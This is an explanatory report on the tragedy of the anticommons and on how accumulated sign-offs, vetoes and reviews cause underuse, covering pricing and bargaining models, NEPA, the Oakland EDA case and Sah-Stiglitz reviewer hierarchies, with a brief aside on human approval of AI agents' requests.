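# The tragedy of the anticommons and gridlock from accumulated sign-off requirements

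## Anticommons, sign-offs and vetocracy: the terms and the question

The tragedy of the anticommons is the waste that follows when several parties can each bar others from using a resource. Anyone who wants to use it needs consent from all of them. If one refuses, asks too much or never answers, the resource is underused, meaning that people use it below the level at which the total benefit is greatest, or not at all. The law professor Michael Heller named the problem in 1998, while trying to explain why shops in Moscow stood empty behind street kiosks full of goods. He and a co-author, Rebecca Eisenberg, soon applied the idea to patents on research findings, and other writers extended it to the permits a builder must collect before starting work.

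The observation is much older. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that the Danube was of very little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary, compared with what it would be if any one of them held the whole river down to the Black Sea. In *Symmetric Tragedies*, Buchanan and Yoon (2000) introduce their formal model of the anticommons with that remark. They built the model because Heller had noted that nobody had yet made one.

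### Commons and anticommons

Heller (1998), in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, defines an anticommons as the mirror image of a commons. In a commons, many owners each have the privilege of using a resource and none has the right to exclude another, so too many owners can lead to overuse, as in an exhausted fishery or an overgrazed field. In an anticommons, each owner holds a "right to exclude others" from a scarce resource, and nobody has an "effective privilege of use". For example, someone with valid legal title to occupy a shop has no effective privilege of using it if other people hold titles that let them keep him out.

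The idea comes partly from Frank Michelman, another American legal scholar. In a 1982 essay, he imagined a form of property in which everybody holds rights over every object, so nobody may use anything without everyone else's permission. Michelman meant this as a theoretical opposite to the commons, and it is hard to think of a real object whose use would require the consent of all humanity. Heller's version needs only several owners with the power to exclude, so it can occur on an ordinary street.

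Buchanan and Yoon explain the symmetry with the example of a large vacant lot beside a village, with ample parking a mile away. If anyone may park in the lot for free, drivers keep arriving until it is so congested that a space there is worth no more than one a mile away. This is the tragedy of the commons, and the usual remedy is to give the lot to a single owner, who charges a fee that limits the number of cars and earns the most the lot can yield.

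Suppose that two people each receive the power to exclude any car. One, A, issues green tickets, the other, B, issues red ones, and a driver must hold both to park. When A raises the price of a green ticket, some drivers go elsewhere, and B loses the money they would have paid for red tickets. Neither considers the other's loss when setting a price. Together they charge more than a single owner would, so fewer cars park, and their joint income is lower than the single owner's. In the model, the number of cars parked falls towards zero as more ticket colours are required.

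Likewise, each extra car in the free lot makes parking worse for everyone already there, and the newcomer ignores this. In both cases, people acting separately cause harm that falls on others, either by adding cars or by adding to the price.

Each power to exclude has to be complete. If A could exclude everyone except one favoured user, A's right would have no value, because that user could expand use of the lot without limit. Likewise, a required approval does not block anything if people can easily get round it.

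A and B both want cars in the lot, and both lose by the outcome. Neither is a holdout, meaning someone who withholds consent to get a larger share of the gain. Suppose a hotel wants to lease the entire lot and has already settled with A. B can now refuse to sign until the hotel gives up nearly all the profit it hoped to make from the deal. If the hotel expects B to relent and B expects the hotel to pay, the lot may stay empty for a long time.

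A and B could avoid the tragedy by agreeing on one price and splitting the takings. Buchanan and Yoon grant that both would gain from such a contract, but they assume that something makes it impracticable and offer the cost of negotiating as a general explanation. That assumption matters because the tragedy need not happen where the cost of negotiating is low.

### Owners, officials, litigants and rules

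A sign-off is an approval that an action needs before it may go ahead, and an approver is the person or office whose approval is needed. A veto is the power to stop an action by refusing consent. A power to delay without limit is also a veto, because unlimited delay has the same effect as refusal. These terms cover many arrangements, and people who complain about gridlock often conflate ones that work quite differently.

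An owner's right to exclude is property, so the owner can sell it. The price the owner asks causes the problem, but a buyer can solve it by paying. Once B buys A's right to issue green tickets, the anticommons is over. Heller writes that collecting scattered rights into usable bundles "can be brutal and slow", but a buyer with enough money and patience can start buying them.

An official has a duty to check and may not sell her approval. A building inspector who does so commits a crime. While visiting Sardinia in early 1999, Buchanan heard about an entrepreneur who wanted to build a resort combining a seaside with a hunting preserve. The project needed permits from several regional agencies, including the tourist board, an agency for hotels and restaurants, and the wildlife protection agency, and each could in effect stop it. That looks like the parking lot with three colours of ticket. But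 the story is an anecdote told to a visitor, and there is no record of whether the resort was a good idea or what objections the wildlife agency had.

Buchanan and Yoon claim only a partial fit between officials and owners, because those who grant permits may not be trying to make money from them and the law may allow a refusal only for cause. These differences can make approval easier or harder to get. An inspector has no reason to raise her price until applicants go away, and an applicant who meets the standard has a claim to approval. But the inspector gets no share of what the resort would earn, so she loses nothing when it fails to open, and nobody can buy out the wildlife agency and merge it with the tourist board. Buchanan and Yoon also mention the zealot, who opposes the project on principle and whom no compensation will persuade. They conclude that the ordinary pressure towards a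 deal may be much weaker among officials than their model implies.

A litigant can usually only delay a project. Only the court can forbid a building, and it may well rule for the builder. But delay costs money, so the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to make a developer change or abandon a project. Rinehart (2024), in *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, retells a case from Redwood City, near San Francisco. The charity Habitat for Humanity proposed 20 affordable homes there in 2014. In 2017 an attorney who lived nearby invoked California's environmental review law to halt them, arguing that the city had failed to assess the effects on traffic and scenic views, including the view from his own house. He admitted threatening similar suits against other projects in the area. One developer removed a floor from an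 apartment building to avoid litigation, and another abandoned a plan for 91 condominiums.

So a litigant can act like an owner and become a holdout, because he can trade away his power to delay, as the attorney did when the apartment building lost a floor. Unlike an owner, he cannot be certain of stopping a project, and a developer with enough money can wait for the judgment.

Some rules limit conduct without giving anyone a veto. A four-storey height limit may be foolish, and it may prevent housing that people badly need, but a builder can design a three-storey building without asking anyone's permission. Ten such rules are a different type of burden from ten approvals, because the builder can satisfy all ten at the design stage without waiting for an answer. Limits and approvals often come together, though. If the law requires a planner to certify the height before work begins, the limit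 now includes a sign-off, and the builder has to wait until the planner is available.

Rinehart makes much the same useful distinction between rules on conduct and points at which someone can stop a project. But he describes vetocracy as "needless delays" to "beneficial progress", which defines the delays as unnecessary from the start. Whether a delay is needed should be an open question, because some delays prevent mistakes, and a sign-off that never delayed anything would be hard to justify.

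The various powers also combine. In another of Rinehart's San Francisco cases, a restaurant called Flying Falafel wanted to open a second branch in an empty shop on Castro Street. A neighbouring restaurant, Gyro Xpress, had no authority to refuse the permit, but it got the permit blocked by using a city procedure to force a public hearing before the Planning Commission, which did have that authority. Elsewhere in the city, Jason Yu gave up on a dessert shop after a 22-month dispute with a rival ice-cream business over city approvals. These cases show how the powers work in practice. They don't show how often anyone uses them, because Rinehart picked them to make a point, mostly from one notorious city, and does not count the shops that opened without trouble.

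### Vetocracy and NEPA

Vetocracy is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a government in which many people can block action but few can force a decision. In *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013) he applies it to the American system of checks and balances, which in his view "makes collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult".

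Rinehart objects that Fukuyama applies "vetocracy" only to Congress, when federal agencies, state governments and town halls have the same trouble. This is not quite fair to the 2013 essay, which lists overlapping federal, state and local authority as one reason that parts of government block each other. But the wider usage has caught on, and it is the useful one for thinking about construction, because a project may need consent from all three levels. It also covers a statute that comes up in almost every American argument about permits.

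The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 US law, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act, including when they fund or approve projects that others build. The depth of the study depends largely on how significant the agency expects the effects to be, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the research arm of Congress. The lightest review is the categorical exclusion, for listed types of action that normally have no significant effect. The agency still checks for extraordinary circumstances that could call for more review, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The middle level is the environmental assessment. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, an agency prepares this short public document when it foresees no significant effect or does not know whether the effect would be significant.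 The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a decision that the project needs the fullest review, the environmental impact statement (EIS). The agency must issue an EIS when a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable, and the EIS also identifies feasible alternatives that could reduce the harm. Most reviews do not require an EIS, according to the Congressional Research Service. At every level, NEPA requires the agency to study effects but does not itself forbid a project. In its 2025 *Seven County* opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the US Supreme Court called NEPA "a purely procedural statute" that imposes no substantive environmental restrictions.

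NEPA gives no one a right to exclude or a formal veto, but it may still cause an anticommons because it creates opportunities for delay. The agency in charge generally may not approve a project until it has finished the review, so a slow review holds the project up even when every official involved is in favour. Other agencies with relevant expertise may send comments, which are not sign-offs, but somebody has to deal with them. Other laws may require separate permits, which are sign-offs in the full sense. After the review, opponents may sue, arguing that the agency did it badly. Records are needed to judge whether the delays are long enough to amount to a veto.

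### The question

Adding sign-offs can cause gridlock, and this report asks when it does. The most developed theory is about owners who set prices, but most of the sign-offs that people complain about belong to officials who may not set any. Findings about ticket sellers might apply to permit offices, or permit offices might stall for a different reason, such as a staff shortage or fear of blame.

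A stopped project is also not proof of gridlock. Buchanan and Yoon, though critical of regulators, accept that environmental authorities have "without question" prevented some development that would have destroyed value, along with some that would have created it. Gridlock in the sense that matters is underuse, which occurs when approvals stop or delay worthwhile projects and the loss exceeds any harm the approvals prevent. Counting delays alone leaves out the harm prevented.

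The same question arises for AI-run organizations, which are only now taking shape. In these organizations, AI agents do most of the work and humans keep certain decisions. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running code, sending messages and placing orders. The natural way for humans to keep a decision is to require a human sign-off, and after each accident there will be a case for requiring another.

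The humans who give those approvals would resemble the building inspector more than the owner of the green tickets, because they have a duty to check and nothing to sell. Unlike the agencies in Sardinia, they normally work for the same employer, so a chief executive who finds two departments blocking each other can overrule both. That makes a standstill less likely, but the agents can produce requests faster than a person can read them, which makes one more likely. Instead of letting requests pile up, an overloaded approver could rubber-stamp them, which means approving them without real examination. The work would then continue at full speed, but the human checks would no longer stop anything.

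## Why many separate vetoes cause underuse: the pricing and bargaining models

Buchanan and Yoon assume that the amount drivers will pay for a space falls by the same amount with each car that parks. In symbols, P = a − bQ, where P is the most a driver will pay in total, Q is the number of cars, a is the value of a space in an almost empty lot, and b is how much each extra car lowers that value. If a is 100 cents and b is 1 cent, a space is worth 99 cents to the first driver. Once 100 cars have arrived, it is worth no more than a space a mile away.

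### What each ticket seller charges

A single owner who charges P attracts (a − P)/b cars and collects P(a − P)/b. That income is highest when P is half of a, so the owner charges 50 cents, admits 50 cars and earns 2,500 cents.

Now suppose A sells green tickets at price P1 and B sells red ones at P2. Drivers care only about the sum, so the number of cars is (a − P1 − P2)/b and A earns P1(a − P1 − P2)/b. A takes B's price as given and raises her own until a further rise would lose as much from departing drivers as it would gain from those who stay, which happens at P1 = (a − P2)/2. Likewise, B charges P2 = (a − P1)/2. Both equations hold only when each price is a/3, a Nash equilibrium in which neither seller can gain by changing price alone. Drivers pay 2a/3 in total, and a third as many cars park as would if parking were free.

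With n sellers, each charges half of what remains of a after the others have set their prices. If they all charge the same price p, then p = (a − (n − 1)p)/2, which gives p = a/(n + 1). The total price is n times that, use is (a/b)/(n + 1), and joint income, which Buchanan and Yoon call rent, is n(a²/b)/(n + 1)². With a = 100 and b = 1, the results are:

| Sellers | Price of each ticket | Total price | Cars parked | Joint income |
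|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 826 |

As the number of sellers grows, each ticket gets cheaper but the total price rises. A driver facing ten sellers would not find any single price outrageous or be able to blame a particular seller for the empty spaces.

Use and joint income fall gradually as sellers are added. A second seller cuts use by a third but joint income by only 11%, and ten sellers together still earn a third of what one owner would. In this model, use approaches zero as the number of sellers grows but never reaches it.

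The fall in joint income measures real waste, because nobody else gains what the sellers lose. The drivers are all alike and pay exactly what a space is worth to them, so they gain nothing at any of these prices. In an ordinary market, by contrast, lower profits may mean that customers are getting a better deal.

The sellers don't stop at the single owner's price because each ignores the loss that raising her price causes the other. Suppose A and B each charge 25 cents, so that 50 cars park and each seller earns 1,250 cents. If A raises her price to 26 cents, one car leaves. A then earns 1,274 cents, a gain of 24, while B earns 1,225, a loss of 25, so their combined earnings fall by 1 cent. A's best reply to B's price of 25 cents is 37.5 cents, and B's best reply to that is 31.25. They keep adjusting until both charge 33.3 cents and each earns 1,111 cents, less than at the start.

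This result is much older than the word "anticommons". The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published it in 1838, using the example of zinc and copper, which brass makers need together. Economists call such goods complements. *Selling Complementary Goods* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and Nisan, 2017) restates his finding that one monopolist selling both metals would charge less in total than two separate monopolists, leaving buyers and sellers better off. Another classic case is a canal with two owners, each of whom charges a toll on one stretch.

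Babaioff and colleagues also show that the gradual decline in the table depends on the straight-line demand. Suppose 99 buyers will pay 1 for a pair of goods and one keen buyer will pay 2. A monopolist would charge 1, sell to all 100 and collect 100. Two separate sellers may instead settle on a price of 1 each, sell only to the keen buyer and collect 2 between them. Neither gains by cutting its price alone, because winning back the other 99 would mean giving its good away. The sellers could also settle on half a unit each and collect the full 100. But if both start from a price of zero and take turns choosing their best reply, they end up with the single buyer, so two vetoes can be enough to destroy almost all the value.

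Total disuse is also possible with only two sellers. If each charges so much that nobody would buy the pair even if the other's good were free, neither can gain by lowering only her own price.

### When one veto comes after another

A and B set their prices simultaneously, but approvals often come in sequence. In *Fragmentation in Property*, Schulz, Parisi and Depoorter compare the two arrangements using a general model of divided ownership. They find underuse in both, and it gets worse as owners divide the rights further and as those rights depend more on each other.

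Choosing in sequence can reduce or worsen underuse, depending on how the later party responds to the earlier one. Suppose two people contribute effort to a joint project, and the second will work harder if the first has worked hard. The first then has a reason to do more. Schulz and colleagues prove that in such cases sequential choices cause less underuse than simultaneous ones.

Prices work the other way. In one example, an author sets a royalty for each copy of a book and the publisher then sets the retail price. The author asks for a high royalty because he knows the publisher will absorb part of it by taking a smaller margin. With the parking lot's numbers, the first seller charges 50, the second adds 25, and only 25 cars park, compared with 33.3 when both sellers set their prices at once. Each additional seller in the sequence halves the number of cars, so five sellers would leave about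 three cars in the lot and ten would leave it empty on most days.

That extreme result requires each seller to commit to a price before the next one chooses. Buchanan and Yoon also let drivers return a ticket for a refund if the total is too high. Permit applicants can seldom get a refund, so if the second office refuses, they lose the fees and months spent on the first approval. An applicant who foresees this may never start, and one who has already spent heavily may accept demands from the second office that she would have rejected at the outset.

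### Could the parties agree on a better deal?

If ten ticket sellers agreed to act as one owner and share the revenue equally, each would earn 250 cents instead of 83. The more vetoes there are, the more everyone gains from a deal, so it is puzzling that a bad anticommons lasts.

The economist Ronald Coase gave this objection its general form in 1960. Under what is now called the Coase theorem, people who can bargain without cost will reach the efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Buchanan and Yoon concede that the excluders tend to be few, whereas a commons may have a great many users, and a small group is easier to bring together to bargain.

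Parisi, Schulz and Depoorter, in *Symmetry and Asymmetry in Property*, add that veto holders are easy to find, because a veto is useless unless its holder comes forward. They expect the difficulty to be strategic bargaining, where each holder waits for a better offer. They also point out that rights are easier to divide than to reunite, because one owner can split a property alone but several people must agree to put it back together. Mistaken divisions therefore tend to accumulate.

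A deal may also leave some of the waste in place. In another example from Schulz and colleagues, a landowner wants to build a hotel on land where a neighbour has the right to graze sheep. The neighbour agrees in return for a share of the revenue, and in their model he does best by asking for half. Because the landowner keeps only half the revenue, she puts in half the effort. The hotel is built and both parties gain, but its revenue minus the cost of her effort is a quarter lower than under one owner. A fixed payment would avoid this loss, if the two could agree on the amount.

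To agree on an amount, the parties need to know what the deal is worth to each of them. Usually each party knows only its own valuation and has a reason to misstate it.

### Unanimous consent when people know only their own stakes

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a group that can accept a proposal only if every member agrees. Each member privately knows how much he would gain or lose if the proposal were accepted. These values are independent, so knowing one member's value reveals nothing about another's. Mailath and Postlewaite prove that, under very mild further conditions, the probability that the group accepts an efficient proposal falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that accepting is efficient.

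The result covers any bargaining procedure that meets three conditions, which Xi and Xie (2021), in *Strength in Numbers*, set out in a review of the later literature:

- Honesty has to pay, so that nobody does better by misreporting his value.
- Participation has to be voluntary, so that nobody ends up worse off than if he had refused.
- The budget has to balance, so that the payments come from within the group and no outsider makes up a shortfall.

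Suppose a road would earn its builder 80 per owner whose land it crosses. Each owner is equally likely to lose 20 or 100, and only that owner knows which. The average loss is 60, so with many owners the road is almost certainly worth building. If the builder could observe the losses, she could pay each owner a little more than his loss and have money left over. Because she can't, the owners who would lose 20 claim that they would lose 100. Paying everyone 100 costs more than the road brings in. Offering everyone 80 works only if every owner accepts, which requires that none would lose 100. With ten owners, the chance of that is about one in a thousand. More elaborate schemes can do better when there are few owners, but under any scheme the chance that the road gets built falls towards zero as the number of owners grows.

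Owners have a reason to be honest, because an exaggerated claim might prevent a deal they want. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, explain why this incentive weakens as the number of owners grows. One owner out of three may well ruin the deal by overclaiming, but one out of three thousand hardly affects the decision, so he may as well ask for the maximum. People who stand to gain are tempted to understate their gains to avoid paying.

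Lower transaction costs would not remove this obstacle by themselves, even if AI agents did the bargaining, because it comes from what people are willing to reveal. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem assumes that the project's cost grows in proportion to the number of people, which fits a case where each additional party needs compensation. The economist Martin Hellwig showed in 2003 that if the cost stays fixed, the problem fades as the group grows. Xi and Xie put the boundary at a cost that grows with the square root of the number of people. A hundred times as many people can voluntarily contribute only about ten times as much money, so a project whose cost rises faster than that will almost certainly fail in a large enough group.

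It also matters whether people's values are independent. Xi and Xie note that an efficient outcome is possible if values are correlated and the designer of the bargain knows exactly how. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this helps much in practice, because the designer would need to know what each person believes about every other person. They prove that voluntary agreement still fails completely in large groups if bargaining ignores who people are and each person knows a good deal about his neighbours but little about everyone else. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a rule designed to be robust. For any fixed share of keen supporters below 100%, the chance of providing the good falls toward zero as the group grows, even if the share is large enough to make providing it efficient.

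Lehrer and Neeman cite the American oil industry as evidence that this happens. Owners above a shared oil field generally agree that running it as one unit is efficient. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the country's first oil discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were not completely unified. The delay fits the theory, though ordinary negotiating costs could also explain some of it.

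These results all concern large groups, and five required approvers are not a large group. The results also depend on the veto. If the government could compel the landowners to accept 80 each, the road would go ahead, though the owners who lose 100 would be worse off. When an approver applies a published standard that anyone can check, there is also less private information to misreport.

### Approvers who may not charge

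The models so far don't cover officials such as fire inspectors, who don't sell their approval. Buchanan and Yoon think the comparison between officials and owners holds only partly. They mention housing permits, where any one of several overlapping agencies can prevent construction, and note that such officials may conflict because they want different things from a project, whereas owners mainly quarrel over shares of the money.

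Parisi and colleagues show that part of the model also applies when no money is exchanged. In their example, a restaurant needs permits from a fire agency and a health agency. Each agency chooses how strict to be, from 0 to 1, where 1 would deter every restaurant. Each wants high standards but also some restaurants to open, so its payoff is its own strictness multiplied by the share of restaurants that open. For the fire agency, this is y1(1 − y1 − y2), where y1 is its own strictness and y2 is the health agency's. The formula is the same as the one for the ticket seller's income, with strictness in place of price.

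The outcome is therefore the same. When the agencies act separately, each chooses a strictness of 1/3, and a third of the possible restaurants open. If they acted together, each would choose 1/4, and half would open. Acting separately also leaves each agency worse off by its own measure, with a score of 1/9 instead of 1/8, because requiring an extra fire door deters some owners whose kitchens the health agency would have approved.

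How far the agencies overshoot depends on how much one agency's demands reduce the number of restaurants applying to the other. In the example, where this effect is at full strength, each agency is a third stricter than it would be under joint control. At half strength, each is a fifth stricter, and with no effect, neither is stricter. If a restaurant could open with a permit from either agency, strictness at one would send applicants to the other, and both would be too lenient.

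The model applies only if agencies have some discretion. If the law fixes the number of fire doors and the inspector only counts them, she has no requirement to set too high. Each agency must also care whether restaurants open. An agency that expects the other to refuse every application has no reason to hurry its own review, as in the case where both ticket sellers charge too much for anyone to buy.

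Delay can discourage use just as a price does. A builder who pays interest on idle land loses money every month, so an office that takes six months in effect charges for its approval, though unlike a fee, the charge goes to nobody. If the two ticket sellers made drivers wait instead of pay, and drivers disliked the waits as much as paying 66.7 cents, the same 33 cars would park. But the 2,222 cents the sellers would have collected would be lost, leaving no gain from the lot. Requirements fall between fees and delays, since a fire door, for example, costs money but also protects people.

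The bargaining model is harder to apply to official approvals. Honest officials do not hold out for money, but the applicant also cannot pay them to agree, so a project goes ahead only if every agency accepts it on its own terms. Agencies can still trade conditions, as when a wildlife office accepts a hotel in return for a smaller car park, but such trades are clumsier than payment. Corrupt officials do set prices, and economists have tested the pricing model on the bribes that truckers pay on the roads of Aceh, Indonesia.

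The parking lot example also leaves out harm to outsiders, which is the reason for most official approvals. Suppose each parked car does 40 cents of damage to the village. The best number of cars then falls from 50 to 30. A single owner who ignores the damage still admits 50, for a net gain of 500 cents. Two ticket sellers admit 33, for a net gain of 889 cents, so the second veto helps in this case. With ten sellers, the gain falls to 463 cents. Some people create vetoes to prevent such harm. Parisi and colleagues describe nature clubs that buy an estate, divide it into tiny plots and give these to their members, so that no developer can easily reassemble the land.

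Fear of blame is a separate cause of underuse. Suppose a project would bring the public a benefit of 10 and might also cause harm of 50. It is worth approving if the chance of harm is below 20%. The official who decides gets no credit if the project succeeds, but she is blamed if she approves it and harm follows. If she refuses, she faces complaints. If complaints trouble her one-fiftieth as much as blame, she approves only when the chance of harm is below 2%. She therefore rejects every project with a risk between 2% and 20%, even though these projects are worth approving on average. She may prefer asking for another study to refusing, because it postpones both the complaints and the blame.

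This kind of underuse can occur with only one approver. Merging two agencies would fix the overpricing in the restaurant example, but it would not change the incentives of an official who is held responsible for accidents but not for unbuilt homes. If she also faced no complaints, she would have no reason to approve anything that carried a risk.

Adding approvers can also make each of them less cautious. If ten officials sign and share any blame equally, but anyone who refuses faces the complaints alone, each will accept a risk of up to 20%, which happens to be the right limit in this example. With twenty officials the limit rises to 40%, so they will all sign some projects that can be expected to do more harm than good.

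## What each added sign-off does to approval odds, errors and waiting time

The ticket sellers, the strict agencies and the nervous official all have a motive for holding things back. Approvers without one can still stop a good project because there are many of them, they make mistakes or they are busy.

### Seventy clearances in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, announced $23 million of public works for Oakland, California, and expected them to create 3,000 jobs. In the main project, the Port of Oakland would build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways. In return, the airline would hire long-term unemployed local people, most of them from racial minorities. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky told the story in their 1973 book *Implementation*.

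*The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes an Economic Development Administration (EDA) project that had funding, apparent support from local leaders and little open conflict. Several years later, almost nothing had happened. A training programme for the new workers needed approval from World Airways, the EDA, units of two federal departments and a California employment agency. After nearly two years of reviews, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed the programme in 1968. That year, the Port estimated that the hangar would cost almost $5 million more than planned and asked the EDA to pay. The EDA used the request to press World Airways on hiring, then turned the Port down in early 1969. The Port did not award the contracts for the architectural plans until mid-1971. By then, the project had created perhaps 100 jobs.

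Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". They listed 30 decision points at which the programme needed a new agreement to continue. They counted 70 clearances across these points, where a clearance is the required consent of one participant at one decision point.

If each clearance is independent of the others, the chance of getting all of them is the chance of getting one, multiplied by itself 70 times. Even very willing approvers then produce poor odds:

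| Chance of each clearance | Chance of getting all 70 | Number of clearances that brings the odds below half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 69 |
| 95% | 3% | 14 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 4 |

The result depends heavily on the percentage. At 95%, failure is nearly certain, while at 99% the chance of success is about even. Nobody had measured the percentage, and *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) found no empirical basis for the probability estimates and concluded that the model's "proof" rests on its assumptions and computations. The two rates are also hard to tell apart, because an office that refuses 5% of requests would turn down only one or two in thirty.

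The table also gives every clearance the same chance, which overstates the odds of approval. Suppose 65 of the 70 approvers are certain to agree and the other five each agree 30% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the chance of getting all 70 drops from 3% to about 0.2%. The number of clearances is therefore a poor guide to a project's prospects without knowing which ones are hard to get.

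Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, kept the probability theory but dropped the assumption that each clearance is a separate gamble with a single try. This made her much more optimistic, and she drew practical advice from it: persist, package clearances together, start a bandwagon or reduce the policy. Some hypothetical numbers show how much each tactic could matter when 70 independent clearances at 95% would succeed only 3% of the time:

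- If the applicant can ask each approver twice, and the two answers are independent, the odds rise to 84%.
- If she bundles the 70 clearances into seven packages, and approvers are as likely to accept a package as a single item, the odds are 70%.
- If each approval halves the chance that the next approver will refuse, the odds are 90%.
- If she drops parts of the programme until only 20 clearances remain, the odds are 36%.

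If all 70 approvers base their decisions on the same fact, such as whether the mayor supports the project, the others will say yes whenever the first does, so the odds of full approval are 95%.

Each tactic has limits. Asking again helps if the official refused because of a missing form, but not if the law forbids the project. An approver who dislikes one item in a package may reject all of it. Cutting a programme back can stop it from achieving its purpose. A hangar without a training scheme would have needed fewer approvals, but many of the people it was meant to employ lacked the skills to work there.

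It is not clear how badly the Oakland programme failed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports that by the end of 1972 the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in the city. After the *New York Times* favourably reviewed the book about the programme, Oakland's mayor, John Reading, wrote to object, saying that a port terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minority workers. Miernyk could not settle the dispute because the regular employment figures covered the whole San Francisco–Oakland area. Fewer clearances would not have solved another problem he saw. He thought the EDA had picked a very difficult target, since many of Oakland's unemployed young people had left school without basic skills.

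The EDA also used its power over the Port's request as leverage in a separate argument about hiring. O'Toole notes that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story afterwards. Oakland therefore illustrates well how approvals pile up, but it does not test the arithmetic.

### Reviewers who make honest mistakes

The clearance arithmetic counts every refusal as a loss, which makes sense only if every project deserves approval. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of organizing reviewers who receive both good and bad projects and sometimes confuse them. In a hierarchy every reviewer must approve a project, while in a polyarchy approval by any one reviewer is enough. The hierarchy rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

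*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison to any number of reviewers. If each reviewer independently passes a project with probability p, all n reviewers in a hierarchy pass it with probability pⁿ. This is the same arithmetic as for clearances, but it also applies to bad projects, whose chances shrink much faster because each reviewer is less likely to pass them.

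Suppose each reviewer independently passes 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. If three reviewers must all approve, 73% of the good projects pass and only 2.7% of the bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how large the loss from a bad project is compared with the gain from a good one. The table shows the total net gain from 100 projects, half of them good, if each approved good project brings a gain of 10 and each approved bad one causes a loss of either 10 or 50. These totals don't yet subtract anything for the reviews themselves.

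| Reviewers | Good projects passed | Bad projects passed | Net gain if a bad project loses 10 | Net gain if a bad project loses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 300 | −300 |
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 360 | 180 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% | 351 | 297 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.8% | 324 | 308 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.2% | 294 | 289 |

When a bad project loses as much as a good one gains, two reviewers are best. A third reviewer does harm even if he works for free, because by then few bad projects are left to catch and he still rejects a tenth of the good ones. When a bad project loses five times as much, the best number is four.

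Sah and Stiglitz give a simple test for whether to add a second reviewer. When two people review every project, requiring both to approve helps if the projects they disagree about would lose money on average. If those projects would be worth doing on average, a single reviewer is better. In the example, the two reviewers split on 18% of good projects and 42% of bad ones, so rejecting on a split is right when gains and losses are equal.

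Reviews also cost money. With losses of 50, the fourth reviewer adds about 11 to the net gain but has to examine the 38 projects that the other three passed, so adding him is worthwhile only if each review costs less than about 0.3, or 3% of what a good project brings. Adding the third reviewer is worthwhile if each review costs up to 2.6.

The quality of the proposed projects matters at least as much as the cost of reviewing them. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best number of levels in a hierarchy falls when the projects are better. If gains and losses are equal and more than seven in eight projects are good, even a single free review by one of these reviewers lowers the total payoff, because he loses more by rejecting good projects than he saves by rejecting bad ones. So a sign-off that makes sense for dangerous projects can be wasteful when a rule extends it to routine ones. Categorical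 exclusions under NEPA follow this logic by exempting ordinary actions from the longer reviews.

### Reviewers who judge alike

The figures so far are based on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. If they always reach the same verdict, the second sign-off takes time without changing which projects pass.

Reviewers may also share some blind spots while disagreeing about other things. Suppose a fifth of bad projects have a flaw that does not appear in the file, so every reviewer who reads the file misses it. One reviewer still passes 30% of bad projects overall, but two pass 21% and three pass 20%, and adding more readers cannot push the figure below 20%. If reviewers still reject good projects independently, two pass 81% of them and three pass 73%. If approving a good project gains as much as approving a bad one loses, the second reviewer slightly reduces the net gain,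 from 300 to 299, and the third reduces it to 264. A reviewer who visits the site, or tests something the others did not, could do much more good than another reader of the same file.

Reviewers may also work less carefully when they know that others will check. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz assume that each person's error rates are fixed. They argue that a reviewer who shares the organization's aims does best to follow a yes-or-no signal, whatever the others do, if the signal is right more often than not for both good and bad projects. They leave out reviewers who ignore the signal and approve everything, because the organization would do better to remove them. That is reasonable in theory, but an organization may have trouble identifying such reviewers.

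Their earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), allows for the problem, since it treats an organization's structure as affecting both the errors individuals make and how those errors combine. Slightly less careful reviewing can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each relax until they pass 95% of good projects and 60% of bad ones, together they pass 90% of the good projects and 36% of the bad ones. One careful reviewer would have passed as many good projects and fewer bad ones.

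### Must everyone agree?

Much of the loss in a hierarchy comes from giving each reviewer a veto. Sah and Stiglitz also study committees, where a project needs a set number of votes. If five independent reviewers vote and four votes are enough, they pass 92% of good projects and 3% of bad ones. When each bad project loses 50, the committee's net gain is 382, compared with 308 for the best hierarchy, but it does about twice as many reviews. In principle, enough reviewers under a suitable voting rule could sort projects almost perfectly, and the only obstacle is the cost of reviewing.

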